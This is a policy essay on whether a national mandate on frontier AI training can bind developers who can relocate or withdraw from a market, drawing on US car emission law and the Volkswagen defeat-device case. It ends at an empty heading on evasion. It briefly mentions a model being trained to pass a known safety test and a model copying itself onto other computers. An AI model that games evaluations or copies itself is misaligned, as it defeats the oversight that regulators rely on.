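# Market access and relocation: can one country's mandate on frontier AI training hold?

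## What a training mandate covers and how a government can reach a developer

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Few companies can build one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten such firms in the United States and puts the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

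A training mandate is a legal duty on how a company develops a frontier AI model, such as a duty to show that the model is safe before or during training. A country that adopts one has to ask what would stop the company from developing the model elsewhere. American emission standards under the Clean Air Act applied to every new car sold in the United States, wherever it was built. But a model does not pass through a port, and its developer can train it in one country, store it in a second and sell access to it in a third.

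### From chips to a running model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to a model, which skilled people combine: data, algorithms and compute (the computing power that specialised chips supply). Data and algorithms are information, so a company can copy them to another continent and keep the originals. Chips are physical goods, so an inspector can count them, a seller can refuse to deliver them, and a chip that one buyer holds is unavailable to others. Only a few companies can design the best chips, fabricate them, or build the lithography machines that print their circuits.

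Chips can be shipped as freight until they are installed. A frontier training run needs thousands of them wired together, usually in one large data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. The data centre cannot be moved and is hard to hide, but the developer does not need to be near it. Most AI development runs on rented chips that the developer operates remotely, according to Sastry and colleagues, and three American companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominate the rental market outside China. A developer that rents chips can therefore leave a country without moving any hardware, provided another country has enough capacity to rent.

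Training is a long calculation that uses enormous quantities of text and other data to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so that its predictions improve. A run can take several months, and developers commonly save a copy, or checkpoint, partway through to see how it is going. They then train the model further to follow instructions, reason through problems or refuse certain requests. This later phase was once thought to use about one percent of the compute, but by mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported, industry observers put it at 10 to 20 percent and many expected the share to grow. This matters for a law that applies to "training" on a country's soil, because the half-finished model is a file, and a developer could do the main run in one country and the rest in another.

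The finished weights are a file too. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model, and nobody can reliably recall the copies. Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*).

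Serving means running a trained model so that users can reach it over the internet. Serving all users takes a great many chips, and by early 2024 most AI compute already went to running models. But a single copy needs only a small part of the hardware used to train it, and the data centre hosting it can be outside the user's country. The developer can also use the model internally without releasing it, which leaves a foreign regulator with no sales to inspect or customers to question.

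### What a mandate would demand

The milder proposals resemble requirements in other hazardous industries. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a licence to develop frontier models could require security against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. They add that standards might later include predicting a model's abilities from small-scale versions before the full run, testing checkpoints during training and avoiding large jumps in compute beyond that used for the largest model known to be safe.

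*Taking control* (2023) goes much further and would prohibit development above a set amount of computing power unless the developer first supplies affirmative evidence of safety. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes a version in which a regulator sets the acceptable level of each risk and the developer must show that its activities stay below it. The usual way to show this is with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which six British industries already use. *Safety Cases* (2024) groups the arguments an AI developer could make into four categories. The developer could argue that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe (inability), that outside safeguards would stop it (control), that it would behave well even if it could do harm (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers judge it safe (deference).

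It is doubtful that anyone could make such a case for a much more capable model before training it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) favours the strict standard but accepts that watertight safety cases for very advanced models may be impossible at that stage. The standard would then resemble the technology-forcing mandates used for cars. Such mandates set a standard that existing technology cannot yet meet and penalise firms that miss it, on the theory that the penalty will make them invent the technology they need. In a case study of car emissions, the American research organisation Equitable Growth (2016) found that regulation forced carmakers to start work on pollution, which they probably would not have done otherwise, and that innovation then gathered its own momentum.

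The computer scientist Stuart Russell applied the same reasoning to AI without using the term. In his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) to the US Senate, he argued that developers should have to demonstrate safety to regulators before releasing a system, as makers of medicines and aircraft do, and that an important side effect would be more research on making AI predictable and controllable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise predicts that developers will compete to build better safety cases. Both are forecasts, and the evidence that forcing works comes from other industries.

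AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* objects that AI does not yet have an equivalent of the three-point seat belt, a proven device that a government could simply require, and prefers tax credits and procurement incentives for now. This seems right as an argument against requiring a particular device. It has less force against a rule that sets a required result and leaves the method to the firm, since such a rule is meant to act before the device exists. But the rule needs a measurable result. Instruments can measure the pollutants in exhaust gas, but there is no agreed way to measure a model's safety. Russell concedes that "safe" is still too ill-defined to serve as a requirement, and proposes to begin with proof that a system will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself onto other computers. If developers can get even that proof only by studying the finished model,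 a mandate that applies before training would in effect ban models above the threshold until research on smaller ones caught up.

American law had not gone nearly so far by the summer of 2026. California, New York and Illinois had passed frontier AI laws, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote at the time that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

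### Product rules and process rules

A tailpipe limit is a product rule, which governs what a product is or does when it is sold. A tester runs the car and measures the pollutant emitted per mile. The reading does not depend on where the factory is or how workers built the engine.

A process rule governs how a product is made, for example by requiring a developer to assess risks before a training run and test checkpoints during it. If two developers produced identical weights, but one carried out every required check and the other carried out none, no test on the weights could show which developer had complied. A country that buys the model but did not host the training must rely on the developer's records, on permission to inspect a foreign company, or on the word of a foreign regulator. It can still make the checks a condition of sale and refuse any model whose developer cannot document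 the training, but the documents describe events in another country.

The argument for accepting that trouble is that a model can cause harm before any sale. Anderljung and colleagues note that thieves can steal a model before its release, that companies use models internally and with paid testers first, and that a developer may never release a model at all, using it to create intellectual property that the developer sells by other means. Sastry and colleagues add that where security is poor, internal use could be riskier than public release, because an internal copy may have easier access to private code and its own weights. A rule that takes effect only at sale covers none of these cases. The federal government's interventions in June 2026 had a similar limit because both concerned release. By ARI's account, the government restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked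 OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time.

Approval at the development stage has precedents. American rules require a special certificate for experimental aircraft, and anyone who holds certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must generally register with the government and submit to inspection. In both cases the aircraft or pathogen is physically in the United States, unlike a training run that an American company carries out on rented computers abroad.

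### Four jurisdictional hooks

A jurisdictional hook is the fact that brings a developer under a country's law. Four are available, and each has its own gap.

| Hook | What it catches | The obvious way out |
|---|---|---|
| Place of sale or service | Any developer that offers a model to users in the country, wherever it trains | Stop offering the model there, or keep it for internal use |
| Place of training | Every run in a data centre on the country's territory, whoever the developer is | Rent a data centre in another country |
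| Source of compute | Developers that depend on chips or cloud services from suppliers the government controls, including developers abroad | Find other suppliers, smuggle or stockpile chips, or train with less compute |
| Home of the company | The company's conduct as a whole, including internal use and, if the law says so, training abroad | Move the headquarters, or do the work through a separate foreign company |

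Several governments can have leverage over the same model. A developer might have its headquarters in California, train in a rented data centre in a Gulf state on American-designed chips, and sell subscriptions in Germany. The United States could act through the developer's headquarters and chips, the Gulf state through the data centre, and Germany or the EU through the subscriptions.

The place of sale gives a government market access leverage, meaning that firms obey because they want to sell in the country. Anderljung and colleagues recommend rules based on the place of sale as a promising answer to what they call regulatory flight, reasoning that people are unlikely to emigrate to get a different model and that companies want the customers. The leverage is weaker over a developer that intends to use its best model in-house, because it has less to lose. The place of training suits a process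 rule better, since an inspector can enter the building and question the operator during the run, but it is easier to avoid because developers can rent computing power remotely in another country.

A government can act beyond its borders through compute, as the United States already does with export controls on chips. A data centre operator knows how much compute a customer used, which can show that a large run took place but much less about whether the customer tested the model properly. Lawmakers can also decide whom a mandate binds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules, notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only developers, while SB 1047, the California bill that failed in 2024, would also have bound compute providers and auditors.

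A developer's home government can see the most of what the developer does. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the whole company because many risks do not belong to any single model. For example, a firm might let a foreign state steal a valuable algorithm, or set an unreleased model to trade on financial markets alongside its other systems. Their sample wording covers any entity that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This threshold determines which companies are large enough to regulate, but it does not by itself settle whether the law applies to a foreign one, so the law still needs a legal basis for reaching foreign companies. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* relies on the same authority over domestic companies when it asks for federal visibility into models that developers use internally.

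### Relocation, leakage and leaving a market

In public debate, the warning that AI "will go elsewhere" tends to combine three different responses to regulation. One is relocation, in which a developer moves its training, or the whole company, to another jurisdiction. This is the regulatory flight that worries Anderljung and colleagues. Moving a training run and moving a company are not equally difficult, and the difference is large. A developer that trains abroad but keeps its headquarters at home escapes only rules based on where training takes place.

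Leakage is the shift of an activity to firms outside the rule without any regulated firm relocating. A commentary in Fortune (2026) warns that if regulation slows American innovation while other countries advance, leadership and influence would shift to them and AI would be no safer. This leakage could happen even if every American company stayed where it is, because foreign rivals would grow faster. Counting departures therefore cannot show whether leakage has happened. That requires comparing the progress and market share of regulated and unregulated firms, and separating the rule's effect from other influences.

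A developer leaves a market when it stops offering a model there. It may go on training in the same place and under the same management, so only users in that country notice a change. Withdrawal may achieve part of the aim of a government worried about what people do with the model, but it does nothing about the training.

Which of these a government should expect depends partly on whether its rule applies to domestic companies, sales or the place of training. A rule on domestic companies alone leaves foreign competitors unregulated, which encourages leakage even in the regulating country's own market. A rule on sales removes foreign developers' advantage in that market by putting them under the same duty as domestic ones, though unregulated firms could still pull ahead in third countries. Unlike a rule on the place of training, it also gives developers that find the duty too burdensome a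 reason to withdraw from the market.

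## How emission standards bound every car sold in the United States

American car emission law restricts which cars can be sold, and it is the best-known precedent for using market access to regulate foreign firms. Congress wrote the main provisions in 1970, when foreign makers supplied roughly 15 percent of new cars sold in the country. The provisions bound foreign and domestic makers equally, but doing so required extensive legal mechanisms, and carmakers still won years of delay.

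### What Congress enacted in 1970

The federal government could already set exhaust limits in the 1960s. Congress was dissatisfied with the results and wrote the limits and deadlines into the statute itself, according to MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a summary by the emission-control industry. The Senate passed the bill unanimously and the House passed it 374 to 1, according to Indie Auto's *Was the Environmental Protection Agency run by 'zealots' in the early-70s?* (2024).

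The act, *Public Law 91-604* (1970), required new cars from model year 1975 to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than the 1970 standards allowed. From model year 1976, they also had to emit at least 90 percent less nitrogen oxide than model year 1971 cars actually emitted. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists the resulting limits in its *Milestones* as 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. The act was a technology-forcing mandate, because no carmaker could mass-produce such a car at the time.

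EPA enforced the standards through certificates. Before selling a new model, a maker had to submit a vehicle or engine to EPA, which tested it or had the maker test it. If it met the limits, EPA issued a certificate of conformity that lasted no more than a year. Without one, the maker could not sell the model or offer it for sale, and no one, manufacturer or not, could import it. These bans are still in the U.S. Code, under *Prohibited acts*. A matching import rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Prohibited acts; penalties*, ties the import ban to customs procedure. An importer who brings in an uncertified car on conditional terms may not drive it on public roads, sell it or even store it at a dealer's premises.

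A certificate covers a design, so Congress also gave EPA ways to check the cars. EPA could test cars as a factory produced them and revoke the certificate if a sample failed. The revocation stayed in force while the maker disputed it at a hearing. EPA staff could also enter a maker's plants to test vehicles and inspect the testing records. Each maker had to guarantee its cars for five years or 50,000 miles against defects that would cause them to exceed the limits. If a substantial number of properly maintained cars of one type still failed in use, EPA had to require the maker to submit a plan to repair them at its own expense, which was the origin of the emissions recall.

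A maker that sold a car without a certificate, or anyone who imported one, risked a fine of up to $10,000. Each car counted as a separate offence, so the fines on 10,000 cars could reach $100 million. An ordinary new car sold for less than $5,000 in 1970, so no maker could treat the fines as a cost of doing business.

Congress anticipated evasion by timing as well. A maker might have stockpiled dirty cars just before the 1975 model year began, so the act let EPA define "model year" in a way that would stop it. The lawful way to gain time was narrow. A maker could ask for a suspension of one year, and EPA could grant it only on four conditions:

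- the suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
- the maker had tried in good faith to comply;
- the maker had shown that effective technology was not available in time;
- a study by the National Academy of Sciences did not indicate otherwise.

Even then the maker had to meet interim limits, which EPA had to set at the greatest reduction that available technology could achieve.

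### Why moving a factory gained nothing

Suppose a company can build a car for $3,000 in Michigan or $2,800 abroad, and cleaner exhaust adds $200. Under the 1970 act, the car costs $3,200 to build in Michigan and $3,000 abroad. Building abroad saves $200, the same as with no emission rule, because the company pays for compliance either way. If the rule had covered only cars from American factories, the foreign car would have cost $2,800, and the saving would have doubled to $400. Limits on a factory's own smoke do create this kind of incentive to move, and some production has moved because of them.

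The standards also protected American carmakers in their home market. Toyota and Volkswagen had to meet them on every car they shipped to the United States, so American firms did not lose customers there to exempt rivals.

Congress required cars built in American factories solely for export to meet the American limits, unless the destination country had different standards, in which case they had to meet those. Read literally, this clause would have given companies a reason to move abroad to build cars for countries with no standards. EPA's later regulations removed that incentive by treating a country without standards as one whose standards differ. In effect, the United States stopped regulating the emissions of exported cars.

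EPA's inspectors also had no right to enter a plant in Stuttgart, a problem that would be more serious for a foreign training run. EPA's rules on assembly-line testing made each manufacturer responsible for siting its foreign plants and laboratories where local law permits EPA to inspect them. EPA could again impose this condition through the certificate, because a maker that wanted to sell in the United States had to accept its terms. But these inspections were a supplement. The main evidence of compliance was the car itself, which inspectors could examine without going abroad.

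### Honda and the deadlines that slipped

Carmakers said they could not meet the limits. The Cry Wolf Project's collection of industry predictions, *Clean Air Act of 1970*, quotes Lee Iacocca of Ford warning in 1970 that the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles". General Motors thought that fitting catalytic converters to all its 1975 models could conceivably stop its entire production.

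Honda, which sold only a few tens of thousands of cars a year in the United States, provided the first striking evidence against them. In 1972 it announced its CVCC ("compound vortex controlled combustion") engine. A lean mixture, with plenty of air for the fuel, produces less pollution when it burns, but a spark plug has trouble lighting it. Honda added a small chamber beside the plug and fed it a rich mixture that lit easily. The flame then shot into the main cylinder and burned the lean mixture there slowly and more completely. When EPA tested the engine late that year, it met the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter. General Motors doubted that the design would suit large cars, so Honda rebuilt the V8 engine of a Chevrolet Impala on the same principle, and that car passed as well.

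Honda developed the engine in Japan, and the law did not regulate where carmakers did their research. Access to the American market was not Honda's only incentive, because the Japanese government was preparing limits modelled on the American ones at the same time. Still, the episode is good evidence that a rule on sales in one country can force research in another. It also weakened the American companies' claim that nobody could meet the American limits.

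EPA postponed the deadline despite Honda's example. It refused the carmakers' requests for a suspension in 1972, but a federal appeals court sent the decision back in early 1973, and that April EPA gave them an extra year, with interim limits that were stricter in California than elsewhere. More postponements followed. In August 1977, with the 1978 models about to enter production and unable to meet the limits then in the statute, Congress amended the act again. The amendments, which the Congressional Research Service (2020) describes as having "adjusted" the car standards, postponed the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon limits to the start of the 1980s and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit to 1 gram per mile. The 0.4-gram limit that Congress had ordered for 1976 took effect in the mid-1990s.

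These delays show a limit of market access as leverage. The government could credibly threaten to shut out an uncertified import, but not General Motors, Ford and Chrysler together, because they made most of the country's cars and employed hundreds of thousands of people. The carmakers got more time but no exemption, and the pressure eventually worked. General Motors put converters on most of its 1975 cars without the stoppage it had feared, and EPA estimates that new passenger vehicles are now about 99 percent cleaner than 1970 models for the common pollutants.

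### Volkswagen and the test that a car could recognise

Cheating began early, with an American carmaker. In 1973 Ford paid $7 million because its staff had done unauthorised maintenance on cars being certified. The best-known case is Volkswagen's, because the company was foreign and the cheating was built into its cars.

From model year 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold about 480,000 cars with 2-litre diesel engines in the United States, all of them models certified by EPA. EPA's laboratory test runs a car on rollers through a fixed, published routine of speeds and stops. Volkswagen's software monitored signals such as steering wheel position, speed and the length of the drive, and ran the pollution controls in full when these matched the routine. On the road it cut the controls back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

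Outside researchers, rather than regulators, found the first evidence of Volkswagen's cheating. In 2014 a team at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit group, put portable instruments in ordinary diesel cars and drove them on public roads, where two Volkswagens far exceeded the limits. When California's air regulator and EPA pressed the company for an explanation, it gave technical excuses for more than a year. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, only after the regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a satisfactory answer.

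Volkswagen agreed in 2016 to a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, much of it to buy back or repair the cars, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to three felonies and accepted a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. It was liable for affected cars whether they were built in Germany, Mexico or Tennessee. Enforcement against individuals was more limited. American prosecutors secured prison sentences for two employees arrested in the United States, but they could not bring the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, to trial there because Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

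Publishing a test encourages designers to aim at it, and an AI developer could train a model to do well on a known test just as Volkswagen programmed its cars to pass emissions tests. Volkswagen was caught because outsiders with the right instruments could measure a finished car. If the rule had instead covered how the cars were made, the evidence would have stayed inside the company in Germany.

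### California's permission, and the states that copied it

Carmakers did not want fifty different sets of limits, and Congress largely agreed. Section 209 of the Clean Air Act bars states from setting emission standards for new vehicles, with an exception that in practice applies only to California, which was already regulating exhaust when Congress created the bar in 1967. EPA must waive the bar on request if California determines that its standards, taken together, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones. EPA may refuse only if that determination is arbitrary, if the state does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or if the standards are inconsistent with the act's requirements on matters such as lead time. Mondaq's *Clearing The Air*, a lawyers' account, counts more than 50 waivers since the 1960s.

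Other states may not write their own standards, but since 1977 section 177 of the Clean Air Act has let them adopt California's if they copy them exactly and give carmakers two years' notice. Carmakers therefore have to build to at most two specifications, producing what Mondaq calls "federal cars" and "California cars".

Nineteen jurisdictions, including the District of Columbia, have adopted California's standards, and the states using its current standards accounted for 40 percent of new cars sold in the country in 2022, according to Grist's *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential — and vulnerable*. California and the 11 states that followed its most demanding rules, which require the sale of electric cars, made up 29 percent of the market, according to an S&P Global Mobility estimate quoted in ARY News' *US automakers caught in crossfire of Trump, California EV battle*.

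### The California effect

The political scientist David Vogel used this history in *Trading Up* (1995) to name the California effect, in which trade can lead governments to tighten their rules. The common fear was that trade pushes governments into a race to the bottom, with each loosening its rules to attract business, as American states had done in competing to register companies. Vogel argued that producers who want to sell in a rich market with strict rules have to learn to meet them. Once they have paid to do so, they have less reason to oppose similar rules at home, and may even support them because they handicap competitors that have not yet adapted.

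Through the 1970s and 1980s, carmakers sold one version of their cars in California and a dirtier one, known as the "49-state" car, nearly everywhere else. Those decades don't fit the cruder account now in circulation, in which everyone follows a big market's rule because making two versions is too much trouble.

Whether a carmaker builds every car to the strictest standard depends on costs as well as the size of the market that requires it. Suppose a maker sells Q cars a year, a share s of them in states with the strict rule. The stricter equipment adds e to the cost of each car, and designing, certifying and stocking a second version costs F a year. Building only the strict version puts the equipment on (1 − s)Q cars that do not legally need it, so it is cheaper only when e(1 − s)Q is less than F. Suppose the maker sells a million cars, the equipment costs $50 per car, and a second version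 costs $35 million a year. If strict states are 10 percent of sales, the unneeded equipment costs $45 million and the maker keeps two versions. At 40 percent it costs $30 million and the maker builds one. These figures are invented, but they show why adoption by other states mattered so much. If the equipment cost enough per car, makers would keep two versions even if the strict states were a very large market.

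New York and Massachusetts were among the first states to adopt California's emission standards, in the early 1990s. Later that decade, carmakers agreed to sell cleaner cars nationwide in a bargain with EPA and north-eastern states that had adopted the California rules or might do so. By the 2020s, Grist reports, many companies were willing to build all their vehicles to California's standards. The states had to legislate first, and they could do so only because Congress had allowed them to adopt California's standards in section 177 of the Clean Air Act.

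Legislation mattered even more abroad. American cars of the later 1970s needed unleaded petrol, because lead ruins a catalytic converter, and most European filling stations did not yet sell it, so exporters had a practical reason to leave the converter off. Japan wrote limits close to the American ones into its own law in the 1970s. The European Community followed about fifteen years later, in a way that fits Vogel's mechanism. German makers of larger cars already built clean versions for the United States, so they had less to lose from a strict European standard than the French and Italian makers of small cars, who resisted it. Selling to America had changed which carmakers were willing to support strict limits, but it still took European legislation to make limits of American stringency compulsory from the early 1990s.

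### Where the rules stood in late 2026

In June 2025 Congress withdrew three of California's waivers, covering its phase-out of new petrol cars by 2035 and two sets of truck standards. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a recent federal regulation. Under the Act, the Senate needs only a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes (Insurance Journal, *Judge Bars EPA Effort to Send California Vehicle Emissions Rules to Congress*, 2026). The main legal dispute is whether a waiver is a regulation at all. For years EPA had treated waivers as individual orders, and the Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian agreed.

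California and ten other states sued on the day President Trump signed the resolutions, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*. At a hearing in February 2026, Judge Haywood Gilliam thought that some of their claims faced "a significant challenge" under an earlier appeals court ruling (Atkins 2026, *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says*). But he also saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted, according to California Insider's *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*.

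EPA then went after older waivers. On 12 June 2026 it declared that four of them were really rules and sent them to Congress. One was the waiver for Advanced Clean Cars I, the package that California had gone back to enforcing (DieselNet, *US judge blocks EPA effort to repeal California emission waivers*, 2026). The oldest of the four dated from 2009. EPA reclassified two more in July, while the state's lawsuit was pending, according to the court's opinion in *California v. U.S. Env't Prot. Agency*. On 2 September 2026 Judge Beryl Howell issued a preliminary order barring EPA from giving effect to the reclassification. In October California asked her to void the reclassification outright (Chiem, *Calif. Asks DC Judge To Void EPA's 'Unlawful' Waiver Moves*, 2026), while the government urged the federal appeals court in Washington to restore it (Goldberg, *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves,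 EPA Tells DC Circ*, 2026). In early November fuel industry groups asked the appeals court to reverse Howell (Setty, *Fuel Groups Say Courts Must Stay Out Of Calif. Waiver Fight*, 2026).

A separate federal lawsuit may matter more in the long run. In March 2026 the Justice Department sued, arguing that California's rules conflict with a law reserving fuel-economy standards to the federal government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration tries to further dissolve California's clean car rules* (2026). A car that burns less fuel emits less carbon dioxide, so a limit on carbon dioxide in effect limits fuel use. Federal judges have sided with California on this point before, Grist notes, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. The suit covers rules dating back to 2012. Only five companies had promised to follow California's rules whatever the courts decided, and their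 agreements expire in 2026.

EPA repealed its greenhouse-gas limits for vehicles, effective 20 April 2026, but kept the limits on traditional pollutants that originated in the 1970 act (Jones (2026), in *EPA Endangerment Rescission Rewrites Vehicle Rules*). In October an appeals court refused to suspend the repeal while young plaintiffs challenge it (Lotshaw (2026), in *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding*). Carmakers still have to meet the limits on carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides in every state.

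Fuel economy standards show that a rule can cover every new car and still require little. The highway safety agency's *Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), which took effect on 30 November, lowered the average that new cars must reach. For model year 2031, the expected fleet average falls from 49.3 miles per gallon to 34.9, according to the National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead*. Environmental groups point out that new cars already did slightly better than that in 2024, as The Straits Times' *US finalises new lower fuel economy standards in boost for petrol-powered vehicles* reports. If so, the standard no longer forces carmakers to improve. Congress had already cut the penalty for missing the standard to zero in July 2025, which is why Grist called the change largely symbolic. California and a coalition of states, counties and cities have sued, according to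 AutoSpies' *It's Official* (2026), while the main carmakers' association has backed the government in court.

California has lost, at least for now, the legal permission to set conditions for selling cars in the state. It has as many buyers as before, and the change did not come from carmakers threatening to leave.

### The conditions that made the leverage work

For conventional pollutants the leverage has lasted more than half a century. It rested on these conditions:

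- The duty attached to the sale, so a maker paid the same for compliance wherever it built the car, and foreign rivals paid too.
- A car earns its maker nothing until somebody buys it. A carmaker could not keep its best engine inside the company and profit from it there, as an AI developer can with a model.
- The market was too large for any major maker to abandon, and big enough to repay the research.
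- Officials could stop the product. An uncertified car had to pass through a port or a dealer, and it could not arrive by wire.
- The finished car carried the evidence. An agency, a rival or a university could measure it years later without the maker's help, which is how Volkswagen was caught.
- The fine for each uncertified car exceeded its price, and withholding a certificate could stop a whole model line. The fuel-economy rules kept their coverage and lost their penalty, and with it most of their force.
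- The standard was hard but achievable, and a competitor proved it. Where the large domestic makers could not yet comply, the government moved the deadline.
- The legal authority held. For greenhouse gases and for California's electric-car rules it did not, although the cars still had to be sold in the same market.

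## When a developer complies, moves or leaves the market

Carmakers met American emission standards because complying cost them less than losing American buyers would have, and they could not avoid the expense by building the cars abroad. A developer under a training mandate faces a similar calculation, except that it could avoid some versions of the mandate by moving.

The choice depends on three quantities. P is the profit the developer expects a model to earn in the regulated country. C is the cost of complying with the mandate. R is the cost of moving training to another country, including new data centre contracts, relocated staff and lost time. In the simplest version, profit from other countries and from using the model internally is the same whichever option the developer chooses, so the comparison omits it.

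### Rules on the place of training and rules on sales

Suppose the mandate applies only to training on the country's territory. A developer that stays and complies keeps P − C from the regulated market, while one that moves keeps P − R, because it can still sell there. The developer therefore moves if R is less than C. Because P is in both amounts, it cancels, so a large market gives the country no more leverage over the developer than a small one would.

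If the mandate applies to any model sold in the country, wherever the developer trained it, moving no longer helps, because the developer would pay R and still owe C. It can comply and keep P − C, or stop selling there and keep nothing, so it complies if C is less than P, whatever the value of R.

The table shows three cases with invented figures, in billions of dollars. Compliance costs 8 and moving costs 5 in all three. Each entry is what the developer has left from the regulated market after paying for that response.

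| Rule applies to | P | Comply | Move training, keep selling | Stop selling, train in the same place | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of training | 20 | 12 | 15 | −8 | Moves |
| Sales | 20 | 12 | 7 | 0 | Complies |
| Sales | 3 | −5 | −10 | 0 | Leaves the market |

If a developer moves its training abroad but keeps selling in the country, the country loses the training run and still buys a model that nobody was required to show was safe. If the developer leaves the market, the country's users lose the model, and the developer trains as it did before.

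A government can also apply the mandate to both training and sales. A developer that trains in the country can then escape the mandate only by moving and giving up the market, which costs R + P, so it complies if C is less than that sum. With these figures, the developer complies with a sales rule alone if the market is worth more than 8, and with a rule on both if the market is worth more than 3. Adding the training rule puts no extra pressure on developers that already train abroad.

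C is probably similar for large and small developers, since documenting a training run takes about the same work however many people later use the model. P depends on sales, so the threat of exclusion works best on large companies. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of whether companies would follow EU rules on AI worldwide, gives the example of small firms that earn 60 percent of their profits in the EU but might still turn to customers elsewhere, because their EU sales are too small to cover the fixed costs of compliance.

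P should also count only the profit the developer would lose by leaving. If a multinational customer can buy the same service through an office abroad, the developer keeps some of that profit. According to the 2022 study, consumers in the EU were unlikely to shift their use of AI abroad in this way, but manufacturers were more likely to, because they could move their operations to countries with looser rules on autonomous machinery.

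### One model or two

A developer that complies in one country has to decide what to sell in the others. If it sells the compliant model everywhere, the rule spreads to countries that never adopted it. Scholars call this the Brussels effect when the rule comes from the EU, and it resembles the California effect in cars.

Suppose the compliance cost of 8 has two parts. Certifying a model for the regulated market costs 4, and selling that same model in other countries costs another 4, perhaps because it refuses requests that customers there would pay for. The developer could avoid the second cost by training a separate model for the regulated market, but that would cost 6, or 10 with certification. Selling one compliant model everywhere is cheaper, so the rule's effect spreads to other countries. But suppose the developer can satisfy the rule by adding a local safeguard to its existing model,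 such as a filter for users in the regulated market, at a cost of 1. With certification the total is 5, which is less than 8, so the rule affects only the regulated market.

The developer pays for certification in every case, so that cost does not affect the choice. What matters is whether selling the compliant model abroad costs more than keeping two versions. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* gives a fuller form of the comparison, which covers only sales outside the EU. A firm sells one product worldwide if

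A − a > B − b − F − D

A is the revenue from the compliant product, and a is the cost of compliance that grows with sales, such as paying more staff to oversee the system. B and b are the same quantities for a non-compliant product. F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules separately, and D is the cost of duplicating production. The comparison shows why a market that is large in absolute terms gives firms a reason to stay, and why one that makes up a large share of world sales gives them a reason to sell the compliant product elsewhere too. Carmakers had this second reason when more states adopted California's standards.

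D depends largely on how early in development the two versions have to diverge. Tesla complied with a 2018 revision of European driver-assistance rules by using a software update to reduce Autopilot features in Europe, and left its cars in other countries unchanged. This was cheap because the versions diverged late. A rule on training data might require a new model, which would cost most of what the original did.

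A training mandate should lead developers to fork early, since nobody can do a pre-training risk assessment on a finished model. If the mandate requires only assessments and records, a developer has little reason to fork, because a documented model sells as well as an undocumented one. A developer has the most reason to build two models when compliance makes a model noticeably worse or delays it. It could then train a small compliant model for the regulated country and keep its best model out of that market. If the small model cost 2 to train, the total would be 6, again less than 8, but this works only if customers would still buy the small model.

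Cheap local versions limit how far a rule spreads to other countries, but they also keep developers in markets they would otherwise leave. For example, a developer would leave a market worth 6 if compliance cost 8, but would stay if a local version reduced that cost to 5.

### How delay weakens the leverage

Compliance can also take time. Suppose each year of waiting costs the developer 6, because customers sign up with rivals and the model becomes dated. Complying then costs 8 + 6t, where t is the delay in years. In a market worth 20, a one-year delay leaves a profit of 6. A two-year delay raises the cost to 20, so the developer gains nothing by staying.

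The loss is smaller if the developer can release the model elsewhere in the meantime. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* expected some firms to launch outside the EU first and comply later, and Apple and Meta have since held AI models back from Europe. A mandate that applies before training makes this harder. The developer cannot do the checks afterwards, so it has to hold the model back everywhere or train another. If waiting cost a further 6 a year in other countries, the market worth 20 would no longer justify the wait after one year.

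Technology-forcing mandates are especially exposed to this problem because firms must develop the technology before they can comply, and nobody knows beforehand how long that will take. A developer that expects to wait for years may give up even a large market, and the more ambitious the standard, the longer it should expect to wait. In the 1970s, Congress postponed its emissions deadlines even for carmakers that could not replace their home market. A developer with most of its revenue abroad, or with profitable in-house uses for the model, could wait out the rule or do without the market altogether.

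A government can shorten the wait with interim requirements that developers can already meet. The 1970 act set such requirements for carmakers that won an extra year. But interim requirements put less pressure on firms to invent anything.

### Evasion and the government's reply

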